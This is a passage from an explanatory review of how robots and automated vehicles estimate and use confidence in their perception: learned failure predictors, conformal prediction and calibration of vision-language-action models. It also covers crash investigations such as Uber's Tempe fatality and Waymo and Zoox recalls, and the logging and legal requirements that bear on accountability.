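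The records do show where the detectors work better. With the SVM, the appearance method reduces the error rate from 43% to 30% on the images where the car drives. With the neural network, the rate falls only from 51% to 43%. Gurău and colleagues suspect that some of the network's apparent errors are pedestrians that it detected and the laser missed, so the true error rates may be lower.

They judge both methods considerably better than always driving or always handing over, based on graphs that cover all thresholds. At *τ* = 0.6 the advantage is modest, except for the SVM's location method, which does worse than always driving (52.8% total mistakes compared with 43.4%).

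The choice of threshold matters even more when a driving error is weighted three times as heavily as a needless handover. The network's appearance method then produces 38.6% needless handovers and 7.4% critical errors, for an average loss of 0.386 + 3 × 0.074, or about 0.61 per image. Always handing over would give an average loss of only 0.49. The method does worse because its rule treats any success rate above 0.6 as good performance, while the break-even rate is 0.75. At a success rate of 0.7, for example, the expected loss is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 for driving and 0.7 for handing over, so the robot should hand over. Gurău and colleagues suggest that higher thresholds may be preferable in practice.

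Scoring recorded images also makes it easy to miss how often the car would switch modes. With the neural network and both thresholds at or near the values above, the predicted state changed so often that the car would have kept the same mode for only about one metre on average. No driver could take over and give back control at that rate. The researchers leave this problem for later work, but a trial with a person in the driver's seat would have exposed it immediately.

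The study never compares past performance with the detector's own uncertainty, so it doesn't show that past performance is the better guide. Gurău and colleagues explain that a fair comparison is difficult because the Oxford group's uncertainty measure applies to one image window at a time, whereas a record of past performance applies to a whole image. If the robot considers only the detections that pass the detector's threshold, it sees only confident answers and will drive too readily. A pedestrian the detector missed entirely adds nothing to the measured uncertainty, but the record does include earlier misses at the same place.

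The drawback is that the car needs earlier drives along the route and a laser scanner to score them, though it doesn't need the scanner afterwards. A record can be used to predict problems from a bike rack that always triggers false alarms or a tunnel that darkens the image, but it has no information about an unusual object that appears there for the first time. Predictive variance might detect that object, so the two methods could complement each other.

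### Learning errors from a second sensor

A robot can also learn what its failures look like and use this to predict them in places it has never visited. Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, did this for a wheeled robot that finds obstacles with two cameras. They argue that relying only on a vision system's own uncertainty limits how well it can recognise its failures. To the robot's vision system, which uses stereo geometry, they add a neural network that takes the image from one camera and predicts where the system will go wrong.

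The labels come from a Kinect, a depth camera more reliable than the stereo system. For each point on a grid in front of the robot, a program asks both systems whether the ground within 10 cm is free:

- If both find it free, the label is "correctly clear".
- If both find an obstacle, the label is "correct obstacle".
- If only the stereo system finds an obstacle, the label is "false alarm".
- If only the Kinect finds one, the label is "missed obstacle".

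The program then cuts out the part of the camera image that shows the point and adds it to the training set with its label, so nobody has to label images by hand. After training, the robot no longer needs the Kinect, so the owner of a fleet could fit one robot with a Kinect and copy the trained network to the others.

Rabiee and Biswas drove a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot, by joystick for more than 1.4 km through buildings and over outdoor surfaces. They collected 120,000 images and about six million image patches, and tested the network on separate drives. It identified the correct label about 90% of the time, averaged over the four labels. This average rose above 96% when they discarded the 30% of patches the network was least certain about.

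The researchers measured that certainty by taking the variance of the network's outputs over 20 passes with Monte Carlo dropout. Their system therefore still uses a form of predictive variance, but for the failure predictor rather than the vision system. Their reason, like the Oxford group's, is that neural networks are prone to false predictions on inputs unlike their training data.

An average of 90% over four labels can still mean many false warnings if failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patches cause failures, and the predictor correctly classifies 90% of those patches and 90% of the others. It would give 18 justified warnings and 98 false ones. A robot that stopped at every warning would make little progress, and only about one stop in six would be justified.

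The predictor also helps engineers find the causes of failures. Rabiee and Biswas grouped the patches for which it most confidently predicted errors and found two main causes: dark edges at the bottom of walls, and reflections or glare. Predictive variance doesn't provide this information directly, because it measures a model's uncertainty without comparing the model's answers with better ones.

### Errors without a distribution over models

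Rabiee and Biswas (2023) later extended the method, in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, to any system that estimates something about the world from sensor data, including geometric programs that have no learned weights to average over. A separate neural network learns the distribution of the system's errors as a function of the sensor data. Rabiee and Biswas propose two sources of labels for this network.

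One way to check a robot's estimates is to compare its sensors, as with the Kinect. If the cameras measure the distance to a wall as 4.0 metres and a laser measures it as 3.2 metres, the cameras' error relative to the laser is +0.8 metres. A more accurate program used for comparison doesn't have to be fast enough for driving, because it can process the recordings later.

The other source is consistency over time, which can provide labels with the same camera. When a robot passes a lamp post, it sees the post from many positions, so its later estimate of the post's location should be more accurate than its first. The robot can work out where the post should have appeared in the earlier image and compare this with where it actually found it:

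error ≈ first estimate − later estimate, converted to the earlier viewpoint

Rabiee and Biswas use these errors to improve visual mapping, in which a robot locates itself by tracking points across images. A network predicts an error score *c* from 0 to 1 for each part of an image. The program converts *c* into a limit *θ* = *θ*max × (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*). (This *θ* is unrelated to the success rate in the driving study.) If a point's error *e* is below the limit, its penalty is *e*². Above the limit, the penalty is 2*θ*(*e* − *θ*/2), which grows more slowly.

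For example, suppose *θ*max is 3 pixels and a point is 6 pixels from where the map predicts it. If the network rates that part of the image as fully reliable, *c* = 0 and the penalty is 2 × 3 × 4.5 = 27. If *c* = 0.5, the limit falls to 1 and the penalty to 2 × 1 × 5.5 = 11. The doubtful point, perhaps in a reflection, then has less influence on the robot's estimate of its own position. The robot can rely more on other points, so it doesn't have to stop or ask for help.

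Over a week, the researchers collected more than 7 km of data with a Jackal robot, indoors and outdoors on a university campus. They also simulated more than 60 km of driving in different weather. They report significantly smaller errors in the robot's estimates. They used a laser scanner to verify the labels on the real robot, so even the method based on consistency over time relied on a second sensor in practice.

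One argument against averaging is that it requires extra passes or networks, which a single small error predictor avoids. Another is that the spread of predictions reveals the size of the error only if the average prediction is about right. If five networks estimate the distance to a blank wall as 5.9, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 and 6.1 metres, but the wall is 2 metres away, the spread is tiny even though all five are badly wrong. An error predictor trained on similar walls could learn to predict a large error in this case.

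The error predictor is itself a learned model, however, and Rabiee and Biswas acknowledge that it can fail on data unlike its training set. They reply that robots can easily collect new training data wherever they work, but that data can't help the first time a robot encounters a new kind of object. The predictor also needs retraining whenever engineers change the vision system, although they may be able to update the old version instead of starting again.

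| Method | What it needs | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive variance | a model that supports averaging | new objects that resemble familiar ones |
| Performance records | repeated routes and a way to score past detections | new places and new objects in known places |
| Learned error prediction | a better sensor or repeated views, plus recorded failures | failures unlike those recorded |

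### Flights and route planning

*Introspective Perception* (2016) provides rarer evidence, because its failure predictions affected a drone's flights. Daftry and colleagues trained a neural network to predict when the drone's vision system would fail, using still images and the apparent motion between them. The drone flew at 1.5 metres per second near Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, with and without these predictions, in denser woodland (about one tree per 36 square metres) and more open woodland (about one per 144). With the predictions, it flew significantly farther on average before the pilot had to intervene to prevent a crash.

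This measure captures consequences that image tests miss. A wrong answer counts only if it would have led to a crash, and a warning helps only if the drone can respond in time. But the measure doesn't by itself penalise unnecessary warnings, so a drone that stopped every few metres could fly a long way between interventions and still be of little use. The results also depend on the pilot's judgement of when a crash is inevitable.

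Interventions are also infrequent, so chance can have a large effect. Suppose a drone needs ten interventions in a kilometre without failure prediction and five with it. If the two versions were equally safe and the interventions independent, a split at least this favourable to failure prediction would still occur about 15% of the time. A drop from ten to five would therefore be weak evidence that failure prediction makes the drone safer. More flights through the same wood would help, but they wouldn't show how the drone performs among buildings or power lines.

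A robot can also use failure predictions to adjust its route before it gets into difficulty. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) feeds the outputs of one or more error predictors into a second model, which estimates the probability of each type of navigation failure. The second model is useful because a vision error doesn't always stop the robot. For example, a false obstacle can block the robot if it appears in a doorway, but may have no effect if it appears beside the path.

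Suppose a planner uses such probabilities to choose a route for a robot that travels at 1 metre per second and loses 300 seconds whenever it gets stuck. A 40-metre route through a shiny corridor has a 10% risk of getting stuck, and a 60-metre detour has a 1% risk. The expected time is 40 + 30 = 70 seconds for the corridor and 60 + 3 = 63 seconds for the detour, so the robot should take the detour. According to Rabiee's thesis, also called *Introspective perception for mobile robots*, planning with these estimates reduced task failures in new environments.

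### Conformal prediction

The methods described so far estimate how likely a robot is to be wrong. Conformal prediction instead gives the robot a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set includes the correct one. It works with any classifier that scores its answers, whether it uses one model or averages over several, and needs only held-out examples with known answers.

Suppose engineers want the set to include the correct action at least 80% of the time and have nine held-out scenes. For each scene, they subtract the probability that the model gave the correct action from 1. A high result means that the model gave the correct action little support. In order, the nine results are

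0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60, 0.90

With *n* scenes and a permitted error rate *α*, the cut-off is the result at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth result is 0.60. In a new scene, the set includes every action with a probability of at least 0.40, since 1 minus the probability must be at most 0.60.

Someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the table. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.48, the metal bowl 0.44 and a plate 0.08, the set contains both bowls and the robot asks which one to use. If the probabilities are instead 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains only the plastic bowl and the robot puts it in the microwave.

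If the new scene comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when all ten results are ranked. It therefore has an 8/10 chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set includes the correct action. This guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities, but a poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks more questions.

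Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, meaning that the scenes are equally probable in any order. Distribution shift breaks this condition. If engineers collect the nine scenes in a tidy kitchen and then send the robot to a cluttered workshop, the new result is more likely to be high, and the prediction set may miss the correct action far more than 20% of the time. Conformal prediction therefore does not by itself protect against the unfamiliar data that averaging is supposed to handle.

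Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average. The sets could include the correct action in 87% of familiar scenes and only 17% of unfamiliar ones, and the average would still be 80% if one scene in ten were unfamiliar. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the scenes where the robot acts alone. If a robot acts alone in 50 scenes out of 100 and asks for help in the rest, all 20 permitted misses could occur when it acts alone, making it wrong in 40% of those scenes.

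Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied conformal prediction to robots that use a language model to plan. The model proposes several next steps and assigns each a probability, and conformal prediction narrows these to a set. The robot acts if only one step remains and asks a person if several do. If the person always picks the correct step from the set, conformal prediction's guarantee also covers the combined decisions of robot and person. The researchers tested this in simulation and on real robots, with instructions that were ambiguous about objects, places, quantities or the user's preferences.

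Tasks with several steps are harder, because each action changes the next scene. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a complete task as one example when they set the cut-off. The guarantee then applies to whole tasks, but engineers need many of them for calibration, and each takes much longer to collect than a single image.

### Confidence in vision-language-action models

Confidence is harder to define for vision-language-action models because they output movements, and several movements are often correct. For example, a robot can reach for a cup from the left or the right, so a model that splits its probability between the two may still succeed almost every time. A model can also assign high probability to every movement it makes while reaching for the wrong cup.

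*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) compares a model's confidence in its movements with its success at whole tasks. One policy they test, OpenVLA, divides each of seven movement components, such as moving left or closing the gripper, into small intervals and assigns each interval a probability. Zollo and Zemel combine the probabilities of the selected intervals into one confidence value and check how well it matches the success rate in simulated tasks.

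Two proposed corrections improved calibration on simulated tasks. The first averages a single model's confidence over several rewordings of the instruction. The second applies Platt's method separately to each movement component, since a model may be overconfident about rotation but well calibrated about the gripper. The simulations did not include problems such as worn grippers and changing light.

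Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, take an approach closer to that of Rabiee and Biswas. They train a small model on the internal features of a vision-language-action model, using successful and failed attempts, to predict whether the current attempt will fail. They use conformal prediction to set the threshold for raising an alarm. They tested the predictor in simulation and on real robots, on tasks absent from its training data. Like the earlier error predictors, and unlike a Gaussian process variance such as that of Keller and colleagues, it needs recorded failures.

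An alarm during a task also has to come early enough to be useful. A detector can be accurate but still fail to prevent damage if it recognises a dropped glass only after the glass breaks. Gu and colleagues therefore measure detection time as well as accuracy. Detection time isn't relevant in tests on separate images.

Hardware trials remain too slow to check calibration closely. If a robot reports 80% confidence and succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, its observed success rate matches its reported confidence, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 56% to 94%. Narrowing that interval to about five percentage points either way takes roughly 250 attempts. At two minutes each, checking one confidence level on one task takes more than eight hours of continuous operation.

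## Accident investigations and accountability

A crash investigation covers a single event, but in far more detail than a robot trial. The best-documented case of uncertain classification is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car running Uber's automated driving system struck her at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used recorded data from Uber to reconstruct how the software had classified her.

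### The changing labels in Tempe

Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It used the label to presume the object's goal. For example, it normally expected a vehicle to continue along its lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary.

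The software predicted an object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's label changed. The table shows the result.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
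| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have helped, because the software did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only while it kept labelling that person a pedestrian.

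At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. At 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The person in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over in emergencies, received no alert when the delay began.

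When the delay ended, the software could not avoid the collision within its limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for how fast deceleration could increase. Its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

The published speeds and limits imply that the car could have stopped in time if the software had predicted her path correctly a little earlier. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 47 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within its limits. A second later, it was only 28 metres away.

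### What the record leaves open

The record shows that the object's label kept changing, but the path prediction used only the current label, without the object's history. The planner therefore never received this sign of uncertainty. Counting the label changes would have given it a warning without model averaging.

The NTSB published labels and paths but no class probabilities. A classifier that gave "vehicle" a probability of 0.51 and then "other" 0.51 would produce the same record as one that gave each label 0.99 in turn. If the probabilities were near 0.51, the confidence was reasonable and the planner did not use it. If they were near 0.99, the classifier was badly overconfident, and averaging might have helped.

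Even accurate class probabilities would not have been enough with Uber's path prediction. Suppose a model-averaging classifier had given probabilities of 0.4 for bicycle, 0.3 for pedestrian, 0.2 for vehicle and 0.1 for other. A planner finds the probability of an obstacle by multiplying each of these by the chance that such an object will cross the car's path, then adding the results. If the software gives a newly relabelled object no chance of crossing under any label, the total is zero. If it instead gives a pedestrian a 0.5 chance of crossing, a bicycle 0.1 and the other classes none, the total is 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19, and the car would brake under the stop-or-go rule with *K* = 9.

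Uber later ran the sensor data through a newer version of its software. The company reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. But Uber had changed the software to keep an object's history after relabelling, allow for jaywalking and brake without the one-second delay, among other changes. The simulation therefore can't isolate the effect of better classification, let alone of predictive variance.

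The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), identifies the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, rather than misclassification. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The investigators accepted that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system and argued that Uber should have added other layers of protection.

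The car already had one such layer, Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving to avoid interference between radars. When Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reconstructed the crash on a closed course, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

### An "inaccurately confident prediction"

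In a later US recall, the American robotaxi company Zoox attributed a defect to excessive confidence in predicting another vehicle's movement, rather than its class. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring nobody. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) explained that the fault could occur above 40 mph, when a car edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. The software might make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep going, plan its path accordingly, and be unable to respond in time.

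The Oxford group warned about this type of error. If the software had given the car a 60% chance of pulling out, that would have justified planning a speed that was safe either way. But Zoox's filing doesn't include the probability, how often similar predictions had been right, or how the software update changed them. Engineers might have fixed the fault with more training examples, recalibration or a simple speed rule.

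Other recalls involved failures that better confidence estimates would not have prevented. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis that could drive into standing water on faster roads. The software had recognised the hazard and slowed down before driving in, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026), so the fault lay in the decision to drive on. A detector's confidence also gives no warning of something it misses completely. In July, Zoox recalled software that might fail to detect heavy smoke, according to a recall notice from the NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator.

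Large collections of incident reports have a similar limit. HASS COE's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, sorted the reasons for disengagements, in which an automated system stops driving or a person takes over. Perception accounted for 17% of the known reasons, predicting what other road users would do for 24%, and planning for 21%. The researchers caution that the descriptions generally identify what the system did badly rather than the root cause. An entry such as "inaccurate object detection" therefore can't show whether the classifier was overconfident.

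### The case for logging confidence

If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, designers can publish *K*, the relative penalty for hitting an obstacle, and use the stop-or-go rule to choose the action. They no longer have to hide their view of acceptable risk in a delay or a hand-tuned threshold, and a regulator who thinks *K* is too low can object before anyone is hurt.

The robot logs the probability on which it bases each decision. Auditors later establish what each object was and compare the logged probabilities with the outcomes. After a crash, they can use this comparison to find out which part of the system failed.

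Suppose a robot hits a person after logging an obstacle probability of 0.03. There are several possible explanations:

- If past cases logged at about 0.03 turned out to be obstacles 20% of the time, the classifier understated the risk.
- If they were obstacles 3% of the time and *K* was 20, the classifier was accurate and the robot followed its rule, since the cut-off was about 0.048. The designers had set the cost of a collision too low, or had knowingly accepted this risk.
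- If *K* was 99, the cut-off was 0.01 and the robot should have stopped. If it did stop, and a person told it to continue, the investigation turns to that person and to the information on the screen.
- If it should have stopped but did not, and nobody intervened, the fault lies in the software between the classifier and the brakes.

Uber implicitly weighed needless stops against collisions when it used a one-second delay in Tempe. The delay favoured avoiding false alarms, but nobody had to state how many needless stops were acceptable to prevent one collision. Publishing *K* would have revealed that choice.

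The NTSB reconstructed most of the failure without any probabilities, using a log of labels, predicted paths, braking decisions and the operator's gaze. The log showed that the system had discarded tracking history, that braking was delayed, and that the operator was looking at a phone. Calibrated confidence would also have shown whether the classifier had reported low confidence. Much of the accountability benefit claimed for confidence estimates therefore comes from detailed logging, which also works with a single-model classifier.

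### Rare cases and selective records

How much an audit can reveal depends on the cases it covers. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported only occasional encounters with people crossing away from a crosswalk. People pushing bicycles across at night must have been rarer still. If the fleet had met 100 of them and misclassified none, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. A broader audit would include more cases, but a serious fault in this small group could go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary pedestrians.

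Auditors also have to establish what each logged object actually was. This is easy after a crash, but a car that mislabels a cyclist and passes safely leaves no obvious sign of the mistake. If auditors examine only crashes, they will find confident errors even in a perfectly calibrated classifier, because a robot rarely drives into something it has rated a likely obstacle. They need a random sample of uneventful decisions for comparison. The manufacturer holds those records, so auditors need access to them. In the Tempe case, Uber supplied the data and playback that investigators used to build their timeline.

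These problems weaken the argument most at the extreme probabilities that matter when *K* is high. Investigators can still use logged confidence to detect gross overconfidence and settle disputes about common situations.

### Moving blame to the person alerted

A cautious system leaves more decisions to people, who may then be blamed when something goes wrong. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hit. The investigators had not yet determined a probable cause.

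Until the remote worker answered, the car deferred properly by stopping and asking. The worker may not be solely at fault, because the designers had decided how much weight the answer should carry.

A person's answer is evidence and can be wrong, so a planner could combine it with the classifier's own probability. Suppose the classifier had given active signals a probability of 0.9, and remote workers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability of active signals is

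0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

With *K* = 9, the car should go only if the probability is below 0.1, so it should keep waiting or ask someone else. If the classifier had started at 0.5, the same answer would have lowered the probability to 0.05 and the car could have gone. Logging the probability before and after the answer would help investigators tell whether the answer was careless or the system gave it too much weight. The preliminary report doesn't include these numbers.

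In Tempe, the alert came far too late for anyone to act on it. The NTSB estimated that an operator watching the road would have had two to four seconds to react. Its investigators also described automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it usually works. Uber had increased this risk by reducing the crew from two people to one. The company still faced no criminal charges, according to Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). An alert fairly shifts responsibility to a person only if they have enough time, information and attention to do better than the machine.

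Some decisions do not appear in a log of individual classifications. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to correct their behaviour around school buses, a month before the Austin incident. In November 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported a new federal inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours and that the company refused. He asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to suspend its service. That decision also involves weighing the consequences of an error against those of stopping, but managers make it for a whole fleet.

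### What the law requires

The NTSB found in 2019 that the United States had no federal safety standards for automated driving systems and that developers submitted safety self-assessments only voluntarily. It recommended making these assessments compulsory and urged states to require plans for managing crash risk and inattentive operators before permitting tests, but none of these recommendations mentions classifier confidence.

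The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets more specific duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 12 requires automatic event logs. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand, override and stop the system, and it identifies over-reliance on the system's output as a danger. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

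The articles do not mention calibration, so a provider could declare precision and recall, which depend only on the labels. Cars are largely exempt because the Act leaves them to separate vehicle legislation, which must take the Act's requirements into account in future.

UN Regulation No. 157 has covered automated lane keeping since January 2021. It requires cars to record when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can use these records to work out whether the driver or the system was in control during a crash. But the regulation does not require cars to record class probabilities, and neither it nor the AI Act requires manufacturers to show that a classifier's confidence is calibrated.
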